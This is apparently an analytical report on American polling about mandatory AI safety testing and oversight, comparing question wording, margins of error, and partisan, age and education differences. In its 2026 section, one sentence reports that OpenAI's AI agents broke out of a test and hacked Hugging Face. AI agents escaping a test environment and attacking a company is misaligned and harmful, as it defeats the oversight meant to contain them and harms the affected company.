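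The question asked about oversight by a "responsible entity", which is hard to object to. It gave the US government or a nonprofit as examples, so a person who wanted voluntary monitoring by a nonprofit could have given it a 10. It described systems that "rival or exceed human levels of capability", and some respondents may have pictured machines far more powerful than the models companies were selling. Monitoring could also begin after a model's release.

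Respondents were much less sure when asked to name an organization. Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems, and the most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose an arrangement picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. The question was about running AI systems rather than testing them, but the answers fit Pew's finding that many Americans trust neither the government nor companies to handle AI alone.

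### What the better samples add

The table compares the questions with two opposing answers. An asterisk again marks a remainder.

| Field dates | Pollster | Sample | Question in substance | For more or continued regulation | Other side | Not sure or no answer | For regulation, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Monmouth University | Americans, by phone | FDA-like agency for AI | 55% | 41% | 4%* | 57% |
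| July 17–23, 2023 | Pew Research Center | 3,813 adults who had heard of ChatGPT | Government will not go far enough, or will go too far, in regulating chatbots | 67% | 31% | 2% | 68% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | Pew Research Center | 5,410 adults | The same, for AI | about 60% | at most about 25% | 16% | about 70% |
| April 3–7, 2025 | Quinnipiac University | 1,562 adults | Government is not doing enough to regulate the use of AI | 69% | 15% | 16% | 82% |
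| April 25–May 5, 2025 | Gallup | 3,128 adults | Maintain safety and data security rules, or develop AI as fast as possible | 80% | 9% | 11% | 90% |

Gallup's 72% for independent testers, Quinnipiac's 69% and Pew's 67% all fall within the 64% to 77% range typical of the national opt-in polls on a single proposal. Gallup's 80% for keeping rules is slightly above that range, while Monmouth's 55% and Pew's 2024 result are below it. The random samples therefore give no sign that the majorities exist only in opt-in panels. They do suggest that opposition can be much larger than the 10% to 20% typical of those panels when a question raises the possibility of a powerful agency or of government going too far.

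The overlap does not prove that the opt-in figures are accurate. None of these pollsters put the same question to both kinds of sample, so differences in wording could hide an error or create the appearance of one. The two closest comparisons point in opposite directions. The phone poll found less support for an FDA-like agency than the opt-in polls did, but Gallup's random sample was more cautious than Bullfinch's volunteers about trading safety for speed.

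None of these questions described a legal requirement to test AI models, so national figures on support for such a requirement still come from opt-in polls, such as the AI Policy Institute's December 2023 poll. The lower of that poll's two results on required testing was 64% support. Pew found that opt-in samples had an average error of 5.8 points. If the poll overstated support by twice that much, support would still be about 52%.

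## Whether support changed between 2023 and 2025, and since

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked Americans nearly the same question about mandatory testing in February 2024, August 2025 and February 2026, and found 81%, 79% and 78% in favor. Differences that small could be due to chance. The comparison with 2023 is weaker because, in the polls described so far, no pollster asked the same testing question both that year and later. Some 2026 polls found support as high as 89%, but much of the apparent rise comes from differences in the questions and answer options.

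### The Maryland question

The Program for Public Consultation first polled registered voters on its proposal for testing decision-making AI programs from February 16 to 23, 2024. Respondents received a briefing and ten arguments, as in 2025. *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that 80.5% of the 3,610 voters were in favor and 19.3% were opposed, while 0.2% did not answer. In August 2025, 79% of 1,202 adults were in favor and 20% were opposed.

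To judge the change, we need the margins of error of both surveys. Kull and colleagues give a range of 1.3 to 1.8 points for 2024, and the margin in 2025 was 3.0 points. Taking the larger figure for 2024,

margin for the change = √(1.8² + 3.0²) = 3.5 points

The two published figures differ by 2 points, well inside that margin. They are consistent with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, which rules out a large change. The true range is probably somewhat wider, because the Program's 2024 margin leaves little room for the effect of weighting. The formula for a simple random sample already gives 1.6 points for 3,610 people.

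The population surveyed also changed, from registered voters in 2024 to all adults in 2025. In the Bullfinch Group's September 2025 survey, registered voters were 3 points more likely than adults as a whole to want proof of safety. If the same gap applied here, about 78% of adults would have favored testing in 2024, and there would have been no small fall in 2025. The respondents also came from different opt-in panels, which could have raised or lowered the result. Precision Sample supplied them in 2024, and the Program for Public Consultation lists Cint, Dynata and Prodege among the suppliers in 2025.

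People's ratings of the proposal hardly changed either. About 70% placed it above the midpoint of the 0-to-10 scale both times. But the arguments against testing convinced more people in 2025.

| Argument against testing | Convincing, February 2024 | Convincing, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should wait for clear evidence of a problem | 51% | 60% |
| Industry already tests voluntarily and can move faster | 59% | 64% |
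| Existing law already makes companies liable | 56% | 62% |
| The market will solve the problem | 49% | 59% |
| Bureaucrats could build their own bias into the tests | 66% | 69% |

On average, the share who found an objection convincing rose from 56% to 63%, while the share who found an argument in favor convincing fell from 85% to 82%. More people found the objections convincing without ending up opposed to testing. If the new panels had just included more people who find any reasonable argument convincing, both averages should have risen. Some respondents may have heard the objections recently, since the White House had opposed AI regulation in its AI Action Plan that July.

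Support also rose from 76% to 84% among Republicans and fell from 88% to 81% among Democrats. Both shifts are larger than chance would usually produce, assuming each party made up about a third of each sample. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, and the proposal gave the government a role in testing, so people may have been more comfortable with the proposal when their own party was in power. By February 2026, though, Republican support had fallen to 78%, while Democratic support was 82%.

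In the same two surveys, support for a treaty against weapons that fire without human control fell from 81% to 74% over the 18 months, the Program for Public Consultation reported. The surveys would probably have detected a fall of that size in support for testing too.

The February 2026 result of 78% is 2.5 points below the exact 2024 figure, but the margin of error for the difference is 3.4 points. The panel suppliers were the same as in 2025, but respondents no longer read the briefing or the arguments. This change of format could hide a small change in support or create the appearance of one.

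### The AI Policy Institute's choice of approaches

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has also polled support for safety mandates three times, finding 80%, 73% and 78%. The three questions were not the same, so the apparent fall and recovery may not reflect a change in support.

From June 1 to 5, 2024, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,481 voters about four broad approaches to AI, ranging from a pause to letting companies develop it freely. AIPI reports 80% support for safety mandates and 24% for self-regulation, which add up to more than 100%.

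AIPI's release doesn't make clear whether voters compared the approaches two at a time, as in January 2025, or could accept several. If they compared pairs, the 80% could be the share who chose mandates over self-regulation, and the 24% the share who chose self-regulation over a pause. That is plausible because in January, 7% of voters chose "no regulation" over mandates, but 18% chose it over a ban. If voters could accept several approaches, the 80% measures approval and isn't comparable with the later results.

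Even if the first explanation is right, the evidence for a fall is weak. AIPI gives a margin of error of 5.0 points for its 2024 poll of 1,481 people, about the same as for a simple random sample of 384. Combined with the January poll's margin of 3.5 points, this gives a margin of 6.1 points for the change, only slightly less than the 7-point drop. The 2024 poll also asked voters to rank priorities from a Senate plan for AI, and 63% preferred requiring safety tests and evaluations of powerful systems. This question, also about safety rules, gave a result 17 points lower among the same people.

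The rise from 73% in January 2025 to 78% in June 2026 is no stronger evidence that support changed. It is within the 5.5-point margin of error for the change, and the 2026 question no longer mentioned certification. The share who were not sure also fell from 20% to 14%, while support for mandates among those who gave an opinion stayed the same.

Stronger evidence of change comes from an AI Policy Institute question that offered a choice between a temporary ban and no regulation, in nearly the same wording each time. In January 2025, 48% chose the ban, 18% chose no regulation and 34% were not sure. In June 2026, 63% chose the ban, 17% chose no regulation and 19% were not sure. Most of the people who stopped being unsure seem to have moved to supporting the ban. Among those who chose either option, the share choosing the ban rose from 73% to 79%.

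Some of this may be due to a change of method. The 2026 poll covered only likely voters, and AIPI gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. More Americans may also feel able to answer such questions. Gallup found that 68% of adults considered themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI in June 2026, up from 60% in 2025.

### How far wording alone can move a result

AIPI asked the same 1,007 likely voters eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI on June 10 and 11, 2026, which makes its poll useful for comparing different polls. The margin of error was 4.2 points. In the table, "other side" means opposition in the support-or-oppose questions and the lighter option in the forced choices.

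| Question in substance | Format | For oversight | Other side | Not sure | For oversight, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required guardrails or no regulation | Forced choice | 78% | 8% | 14% | 91% |
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | Support or oppose | 71% | 13% | 16% | 85% |
| Government focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | Forced choice | 69% | 19% | 12% | 78% |
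| Formal review, compared to drug approval, or light-touch oversight | Forced choice | 68% | 20% | 12% | 77% |
| Required or voluntary government review | Forced choice | 65% | 22% | 14% | 75% |
| A formal safety review before release | Support or oppose | 65% | 19% | 15% | 77% |
| Government-led or company-led safety standards | Forced choice | 62% | 24% | 14% | 72% |
| Government experts test models for national security risks | Support or oppose | 59% | 23% | 18% | 72% |

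Support ranged from 59% to 78% within a single questionnaire, depending on how the question was framed. The AI Policy Institute presents this range as proof that support persists under any framing, which is fair, since oversight led by at least five to two every time. But the 19-point range also means that one can't treat differences between polls as changes in opinion when their wording differs.

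Across the 28 possible pairs of these questions, results differ by 7 points on average, and by 10 points or more in a quarter of the pairs. If one pollster had asked one of these questions in 2023 and another had asked a different one in 2025, support would have appeared to rise or fall by that much even if no one had changed their mind. Chance differences between the two samples would add a few more points.

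The eight questions probably understate how much results depend on wording. They all came from one sponsor, and respondents answered them in a single sitting, which may have encouraged consistent answers. When sponsors with opposing aims wrote the questions about California's SB 1047, results ranged from 28% to 77% within four months.

The bill that drew 71% support would have companies run the tests, while the proposal that drew 59% would have government experts run them. Both questions included arguments for and against, so the 12-point difference can't be explained by only one of them raising objections. As in earlier polls, support seems to have been lower when the government had a larger role, though the arguments in the two questions also differed.

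### Comparisons with 2023

In polls about showing that AI is safe before release, support was 65% in July 2023 (AIPI) and 76% in September 2025 (Demand Progress). This 11-point gap is weak evidence that support rose, because differences in wording can produce a gap that large, and the gap disappears when undecided respondents are excluded.

The closest match to a 2023 question about testing is the bill in AIPI's June 2026 poll. In December 2023, 67% supported requiring tests of all models to make sure that nobody could use them to create biological weapons. In 2026, 71% supported the bill, which covered only the most powerful systems but any kind of misuse. Respondents in 2026 also read an argument on each side. The 4-point difference would be within the margin of error even if the questions had been identical.

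Monmouth University found 55% support for a federal AI agency in January 2023, and the Program for Public Consultation found 80% in February 2026. That gap is wider than the spread in AIPI's eight questions, so opinion may have moved. But Monmouth's phone poll described an FDA-like agency, while the Program's online survey described one that would monitor AI programs, recommend policies and enforce rules. The Program had already found more than 70% support in February 2024, only 13 months after Monmouth's poll. These polls don't show whether opinion shifted quickly in 2023, when ChatGPT was new, or whether much of the gap comes from the different methods.

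The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to surveys by Gallup and Bentley University (Gallup, 2026). The Maryland results show no sign that support for testing simply followed these attitudes, in which case it would probably have dropped in 2025 and then recovered. People may want a technology tested whether they like it or fear it, much as they do with medicines.

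### The polls of 2026

Two events put testing in the news before the spring polls. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. The partners were to use it for defense. News also broke that the White House was considering an executive order to create a formal government review of new models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the review to the FDA's approval of drugs.

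On May 7, the Institute for Family Studies, a family policy think tank, worked with YouGov to poll 1,000 Americans about vetting AI systems for safety. The institute's *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports that 82% of voters supported the White House's proposal to do this, 4% opposed it and 14% were neutral. Voters were only part of the sample, and the article gives no margin of error. In questions that didn't attribute the policy to the White House, 88% wanted evaluations for national security and 87% for the well-being of children and families.

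AIPI asked about the same White House plan five weeks later and found 65% support and 19% opposition. The 17-point drop in support may be due to differences between the polls. AIPI told respondents that opponents feared red tape, slower innovation and too much control by officials, while the institute's article mentions no such objection in its question. The option to answer "neutral" may also have attracted some mild opponents.

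A survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked only Republican voters to choose among three options. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (May 14, 2026) reported that 71% preferred mandatory independent security testing, 17% voluntary testing by companies and 12% release without testing. In AIPI's June poll, 62% of Republicans chose required government review and 24% voluntary review. The mention of independent testers may have made a legal requirement more appealing, though AIPI also offered a "not sure" answer, which 14% of Republicans chose.

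The highest support for review before release in 2026 came from a poll of 1,690 adults that Verasight conducted and funded itself on June 18 and 19. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% supported requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, including 53% who supported it strongly, while 11% opposed it. The same shares supported and opposed requiring companies to publish their safety test results. The margin of error was 2.8 points.

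These questions apparently had no "not sure" option, since the published answers add up to 100%. When Verasight offered that option in a question about whether the government or AI companies should have the final say on safety, 35% chose it. Independent review drew 89% support in Verasight's poll. A week earlier, AIPI's testing bill drew 71% support, or 85% among people with a view. Most of the 18-point gap therefore comes from how the two polls treated undecided respondents.

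Verasight also found that 80% would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. This question is the closest in the survey to government certification, but the power is weaker because the government would first have to find a risk.

Over the summer, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, an Anthropic researcher publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to slow development of the most advanced models. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20 found that 69% had followed news of AI companies' calls for a slowdown and more oversight. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports that 73% thought it more important for the United States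 to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% thought the reverse.

Quinnipiac University then polled 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. It found that 86% supported and 9% opposed requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Quinnipiac didn't mention tests in the question.

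In Gallup's similar trade-off question in spring 2025, 80% put safety rules ahead of speed. The rise to 86% may not be a response to an alarming summer, since opposition was 9% in both polls and about 90% of those who took a side in each gave the cautious answer. Requiring companies to meet new standards is a bigger step than keeping existing rules, so the same level of support could still reflect a somewhat stronger demand for regulation. Gallup's summary of its June 2026 survey includes no new figure for this trade-off or for testing.

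An asterisk in the table again marks a remainder.

| Field dates, 2026 | Sponsor and pollster | Sample | Proposal in substance | Support | Oppose | Not sure or no answer | Support among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 11–26 | Program for Public Consultation | 2,509 adults | New decision-making programs must pass a government-designed test | 78% | 22% | 0% | 78% |
| May 7 | Institute for Family Studies, YouGov | Voters among 1,000 Americans | White House proposal to vet AI systems for safety | 82% | 4% | 14% neutral | 95% |
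| June 10–11 | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters | Companies must run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% | 85% |
| June 18–19 | Verasight | 1,690 adults | Independent review before deployment | 89% | 11% | 0% | 89% |
| September 24–27 | Quinnipiac University | 1,202 adults | Companies must meet independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% | 9% | 5%* | 91% |

### Before and after the incidents

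The policy and the sample differ from row to row, so the table doesn't show that the public grew more worried with each incident. The February question is the only one in the table asked before the April news about Claude Mythos and the White House review, and it was about loan and hiring software. The only row from after the Hugging Face attack is about standards.

Two general questions that pollsters repeated during 2026 suggest a smaller change in mood. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, despite the Mythos announcement and the Hugging Face attack in between. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. If both Reuters/Ipsos polls had about 1,300 respondents, the margin of error for that 3-point change would be nearly 4 points.

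In Quinnipiac's polls, people's opposition to a new data center in their community rose more clearly, from 65% in March to 72% in September. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) links the backlash against data centers to rising electricity prices, which have little to do with whether a model is safe to release.

The same article reports that President Trump announced a voluntary safety agreement with technology executives the day before Quinnipiac published its results. The agreement includes outside safety assessments of AI models. Quinnipiac had finished interviewing two days before the announcement, so the 86% who wanted required standards did not yet know about the agreement.

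## How Democrats, Republicans and independents differ

In almost every national poll that gives results by party, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents support AI safety rules. Democrats have usually been more supportive than Republicans, by as much as 12 points. Since January 2025, however, support has sometimes been equal in the two parties and occasionally higher among Republicans.

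| Field dates | Pollster | Sample | Proposal in substance | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 16–23, 2024 | Program for Public Consultation | Registered voters | New decision-making programs must pass tests before use | 88% | 76% | 71% |
| June 1–5, 2024 | AI Policy Institute | Voters | Safety mandates with government certification | 84% | 76% | not published |
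| January 19–21, 2025 | AI Policy Institute | Online respondents | The same, rather than no regulation | 74% | 74% | 70% |
| April 25–May 5, 2025 | Gallup | Adults | Keep AI safety and data security rules, even if development slows | 88% | 79% | 79% |
| July 30–August 7, 2025 | Program for Public Consultation | Adults | New decision-making programs must pass tests before use | 81% | 84% | 63% |
| June 10–11, 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Likely voters | Required guardrails rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% | 74% |
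| June 10–11, 2026 | AI Policy Institute | Likely voters | Companies must run safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 69% |

Some of these gaps could be due to chance. If each party made up a third of AIPI's June 2024 sample, the margin of error for the gap was about 10 points, more than the Democrats' 8-point lead. The 9-point lead in Gallup's larger poll is less likely to be due to chance. Under the same assumption, the margin of error for that gap would be 5 to 6 points, even after allowing for weighting.

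### The Maryland reversal

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found the largest shifts by party. Between February 2024 and August 2025, support for the testing proposal it polled on rose 8 points among Republicans and fell 7 points among Democrats.

The Program does not publish the number of respondents in each party. But its party results average out to its toplines only if independents made up about 15% of each sample and each party a little over 40%. That implies about 1,500 Republicans in 2024 and 500 in 2025, with margins of 2.2 and 3.2 points. For Republicans, then,

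margin for the change = √(2.2² + 3.2²) = 3.9 points

The margin of error for the change among Democrats is 3.8 points. The changes among Democrats and Republicans are both about twice as large as chance alone would usually produce. If weighting widened the margins as much as it did in NORC's 2023 survey, they would be about 5 points, and both changes would still exceed them. Independents' support fell by 8 points, but the 2025 sample included only about 180 of them, so the margin for that change is also 8 points before any allowance for weighting.

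The clear Democratic lead appears to have disappeared by 2025. It is less certain that Republicans overtook Democrats, because their 3-point lead that year is smaller than the poll's margin of error of nearly 5 points.

The Program also asked both samples about five other proposals, which help show what changed. The table's 2024 figures come from Kull and colleagues, and its 2025 figures come from the Program for Public Consultation.

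| Proposal | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2025 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test decision-making programs before use | 76% | 84% | 88% | 81% |
| Audit programs already in use | 74% | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| Make companies disclose training data to the government | 67% | 77% | 81% | 76% |
| Label deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) | 83% | 83% | 85% | 81% |
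| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 83% | 83% | 86% | 78% |
| Seek a treaty against weapons that fire without human control | 77% | 75% | 85% | 77% |

Republican support rose by 8 to 10 points on the three proposals that would let the government inspect companies' AI programs, and stayed the same or slipped on the other three. Democratic support fell on all six proposals.

### Trust in the party that holds the White House

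Partisans may trust the government more when their own party holds the White House, and Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden between the two surveys. A Republican who feared that Biden's officials would misuse the tests might accept the same tests under Trump.

The Republican results fit this explanation well, since Republicans' support grew only where the government would gain power over AI companies. On average, 83% of Republicans found an argument for testing convincing in both years, while the share who found an objection convincing rose from 59% to 68%. Something other than the arguments therefore probably raised their support, plausibly trust in the people who would run the tests.

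Republicans were not simply adopting their president's position either. The White House came out against AI regulation in July 2025, shortly before the second survey, so Republican support should have fallen if they had followed its lead.

The explanation fits Democrats less well. Distrust of Trump's officials could make them warier of government tests, but it is a weaker reason to stop supporting a ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements, and their support for that ban fell by 8 points. A broad decline like this could come from the change of panels and population, since the Democrats in the second sample may have been less keen on AI rules of any kind. The same change could also explain the Republican results, but only if it affected their answers on just three of the six proposals.

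In a 2025 survey by the Program for Public Consultation, Republicans were slightly more supportive of testing than Democrats, but support was lower in the most Republican states (74%) than in the most Democratic ones (85%). Each group of states included about a quarter of respondents, so the 11-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Other differences between the states, such as income or schooling, may matter more than party.

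The Republican gain did not fully last. In February 2026, 78% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats supported mandatory testing when the Program asked a one-line version of the question. Trump was still in office, so trust in the president's party can't explain why Republican support fell back toward its 2024 level, but the shorter question might. The Democrats' lead was still only 4 points, compared with 12 under Biden.

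A pollster could test whether trust in the party in power affects support with an experiment. A random half of the sample would read that the Trump administration would oversee the tests, and the other half would read the same proposal with no mention of the administration. If trust matters, naming the administration should raise support among Republicans and lower it among Democrats. Pollsters could also re-interview the same people after the presidency next changes party, which would rule out differences between panels as the cause of any shift. Republican support should then fall and Democratic support rise.

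### Naming the White House in 2026

No poll described here included that experiment, but some pollsters came close in 2026 by asking about a review of new models that the White House was considering. According to Fortune (2026), the review would be a reversal of the White House's hands-off approach.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters supported the White House's proposal in its May 7 poll with YouGov, while 3% and 5% opposed it. The remaining 7% of Trump voters and 16% of Harris voters were presumably neutral, which would account for 9 points of the 11-point gap in support.

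The institute had expected Harris voters to be less supportive of a policy from Trump's White House. When it asked about evaluations for national security and family well-being without mentioning the White House, Harris and Trump voters supported them equally. This fits the explanation that distrust of the White House had lowered Harris voters' support. But these questions also named a specific purpose for the evaluations, which may by itself have persuaded some Harris voters.

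The AI Policy Institute asked eight questions about federal oversight in June 2026, which allow a wider comparison. The table shows support for the oversight option, taken from the institute's toplines.

| Question in substance | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Democratic lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forced choice** | | | | |
| Required guardrails or no regulation | 82% | 77% | 74% | 5 |
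| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 74% | 62% | 70% | 12 |
| Formal review, compared to drug approval, or light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | 63% | 12 |
| Required or voluntary government review | 70% | 62% | 62% | 8 |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 67% | 61% | 57% | 6 |
| **Support or oppose** | | | | |
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 69% | 0 |
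| A formal safety review that White House officials are considering | 64% | 66% | 65% | −2 |
| Government experts test models for national security risks | 56% | 65% | 56% | −9 |

The poll included 362 Democrats, 339 Republicans and 305 independents, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026). After allowing for weighting, a gap between the two parties must be at least 9 or 10 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Only the two 12-point gaps are clearly above that threshold. The pattern across the eight questions is more informative than any single gap. Democrats led in all five forced-choice questions, by 9 points on average, but in none of the support-or-oppose questions.

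The lighter options in the forced-choice questions may explain part of this. They included goals that appeal to many Republicans, such as helping American companies develop AI quickly, and slightly more Republicans than Democrats chose them in each question. The support-or-oppose questions offered nothing similar, although all three mentioned objections.

Democrats seem to have been warier when a question described what the current administration was doing. Among Democrats, 15% opposed the testing bill, 24% opposed the review that White House officials were considering, and 28% opposed the tests that the federal government was already arranging with companies. Among Republicans, opposition rose only from 14% to 18%. When the question did not mention the White House, 70% of Democrats wanted government review to be required, so they were not hostile to it in general.

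Question order may have added to this wariness. In the published questionnaire, the item about government experts came right after questions about respondents' views of Biden and Trump. If people saw the questions in that order, many Democrats had just said they disliked the president when they reached the item about government experts.

Results by 2024 vote offer less support for the trust explanation. Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to support the formal White House review (68% to 64%), whereas the Institute for Family Studies had found higher support among Trump voters. Support for tests by government experts was nearly equal, at 60% of Harris voters and 61% of Trump voters. But 71% of Harris voters preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 59% of Trump voters.

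When the poll's respondents had to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute had found almost no difference on that choice (47% and 48%). The parties have moved apart on whether to halt AI development, even though they agree on a bill to require tests. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences in the poll "negligible" and puts the widest at 11 points, on export controls, but its own toplines include this 17-point gap and the two 12-point gaps above.

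### A poll of Republicans only

Morning Consult interviewed 750 Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation from May 8 to 10, 2026, with a margin of error of 4 points. The Hill reported that 71% chose mandatory independent testing. A month later, a similar share of Republicans, 72%, supported AIPI's testing bill.

Trump's name does not seem to have been necessary for that support. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 76% supported a plan, attributed to Trump, for the government to test advanced systems before release, and 85% supported mandatory audits by independent third parties in a question that did not mention him. But respondents had already read several questions that cited Trump or his officials in favor of safeguards, which may have influenced their later answers, including those behind the 71%.

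The poll also asked Republicans about certification, which few polls do. 50% chose a safety review like the FDA's for new drugs, 41% chose a rule that the government must approve AI systems as safe and secure before release, and 9% chose neither. These results do not show that 91% of Republicans want government certification, because the question offered no lighter rule, such as testing by companies, and no "unsure" option.

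The sponsor has a clear interest in these results. The week it published them, it sent the White House a letter recommending mandatory tests of advanced models, according to Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*. Vanderbilt University, a pollster with less stake in the results, also found Republicans at least as favorable to AI rules as Democrats. In March 2026, Axios reported in *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favored regulating AI, though the question was not about testing.

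### The federal testing office

AIPI has asked twice whether Congress should write the government's AI testing office into law, so that a new administration could not easily close it. In January 2025, when the office was called the AI Safety Institute, 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans said yes. In June 2026, after it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans did.

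| Group | Support, January 2025 | Not sure, January 2025 | Support, June 2026 | Not sure, June 2026 | Support among those with a view, 2025 | Support among those with a view, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 63% | 26% | 67% | 15% | 85% | 79% |
| Republicans | 48% | 38% | 66% | 16% | 77% | 79% |
| Independents | 57% | 34% | 57% | 29% | 86% | 81% |

The 18-point rise among Republicans is about twice its margin of error, but support hardly changed among those who gave an opinion. The share who were not sure fell by 22 points, and most of those people seem to have ended up in favor.

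In an AI Policy Institute poll conducted from January 19 to 21, 2025, as Trump's term began, Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to prefer safety mandates to no regulation. These mandates included a government board that would certify models. Republicans' doubts were about a government office, which the poll question said a law would keep stable "regardless of administration". Some Republicans may have taken this wording as a limit on their new president.

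By 2026 the same law would have protected an office run by Trump's own administration. The trust explanation fits this well, but the question's wording also changed. The earlier question mentioned responsible development and individual rights. In 2026, the AI Policy Institute described an office that examines American and foreign systems for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and that had recently reached testing agreements with major companies. Republicans tend to like security measures, as their 72% support for export controls in the same poll suggests. The office's new name also dropped the word "safety", and the new question included an argument on each side. Because the president, the name and the wording all changed, it is impossible to tell from the two results which change mattered.

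### Why independents are less supportive

Independents were less supportive than Democrats or Republicans in both Maryland surveys, and the gap was wider in 2025, when 63% of them favored testing and 37% opposed it. This may be partly because they follow the subject less. In 2025, the Program for Public Consultation found that 53% of independents had heard a lot or some about recent developments in AI, compared with 71% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans, and that one in five independents had heard nothing.

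Independents' other answers seem to reflect detachment more than hostility. On average, 74% of them found each argument for testing convincing, compared with 83% in each party, but they were also the least convinced by the objections. A quarter of independents rated the proposal "just tolerable", compared with 13% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats.

Low attention can't fully explain independents' lower support for testing. In 2024, the Program for Public Consultation found that 74% of independents had heard a lot or some about AI, slightly more than Republicans, but they still supported testing less. The later sample included adults who were not registered to vote, which may be why its independents were so much less attentive.

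In AIPI's polls, independents differ from Democrats and Republicans mainly in being less certain. On the June 2026 testing bill, 22% of independents were not sure, compared with 13% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans, and only 9% of independents were opposed. Of the independents who gave an opinion, 88% supported the bill, slightly more than in either party. In January 2025, a quarter of independents were not sure about safety mandates, and support among the rest was again as high as in the parties.

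The Maryland surveys had no "not sure" option, so some unsure independents probably opposed a proposal they knew little about. That doesn't fully explain the 37% who were opposed, because even if every undecided independent in AIPI's poll had opposed the testing bill, opposition would have been 31%.

The two pollsters also seem to define "independents" differently. Independents made up about 30% of AIPI's sample, and 62% of them leaned toward a party. They made up only about 15% of the Program's samples, probably because it counted people who lean toward a party as members of it. The remaining independents have little attachment to either party, and neither party's leaders are likely to guide their views on AI. Many in AIPI's broader group also lack this guidance. The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI* found that in late 2023, 49% of independents were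 not sure whether they trusted Biden or Trump more on AI, compared with 25% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans.

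## How age, education and familiarity with AI matter

Support for mandatory testing rises with education in both national polls that report results by education level. The pattern by age is less clear, because young people were among the strongest supporters in one survey and the weakest in another. Pollsters have rarely published support for testing by familiarity with AI, so most evidence on familiarity comes from questions about regulation in general.

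### Two polls that disagree about young people

In August 2025, 79% of adults in the Program for Public Consultation's Maryland survey favored testing decision-making programs before use. The table gives the share in favor by age, education and income.

| Age | Favor | Education | Favor | Income | Favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 84% | High school or less | 75% | Under $30,000 | 72% |
| 35–44 | 83% | Some college | 78% | $30,000–50,000 | 71% |
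| 45–54 | 78% | Bachelor's degree | 82% | $50,000–75,000 | 81% |
| 55–64 | 69% | Postgraduate | 93% | $75,000–100,000 | 79% |
| 65 and over | 80% | | | $100,000–150,000 | 86% |
| | | | | Over $150,000 | 87% |

The Program does not give the size of each group. If 350 of the 1,202 respondents were under 35 and 200 were aged 55 to 64, the margin of error for the gap between those groups would be about 7.5 points, half the gap the survey found. The 4-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups could easily be chance. The result for ages 55 to 64 is the lowest of five, and the lowest of several results is usually low partly by chance, so a repeat of the survey would probably find a smaller dip.

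The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of likely voters found a very different pattern. The table shows support for the oversight option in the poll's eight questions on federal oversight. The last two columns leave out unsure respondents.

| Question in substance | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | 18–34, with a view | 65+, with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required guardrails or no regulation | 75% | 71% | 79% | 84% | 90% | 95% |
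| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests | 46% | 72% | 76% | 83% | 59% | 95% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 55% | 69% | 67% | 78% | 66% | 90% |
| Formal review, compared to drug approval, or light-touch oversight | 53% | 67% | 66% | 79% | 64% | 87% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 50% | 62% | 67% | 74% | 64% | 83% |
| A formal safety review before release | 44% | 69% | 66% | 74% | 56% | 86% |
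| Government-led or company-led standards | 49% | 62% | 54% | 75% | 58% | 83% |
| Government experts test for national security risks | 51% | 60% | 59% | 64% | 66% | 76% |

Voters aged 65 and over were the most supportive on every question, and voters under 35 were the least supportive on all but one. The two polls found fairly similar support among older people. Among people under 35, 84% favored testing in the Maryland survey, but only 46% supported the testing bill in the other poll, with 32% opposed and 22% not sure.

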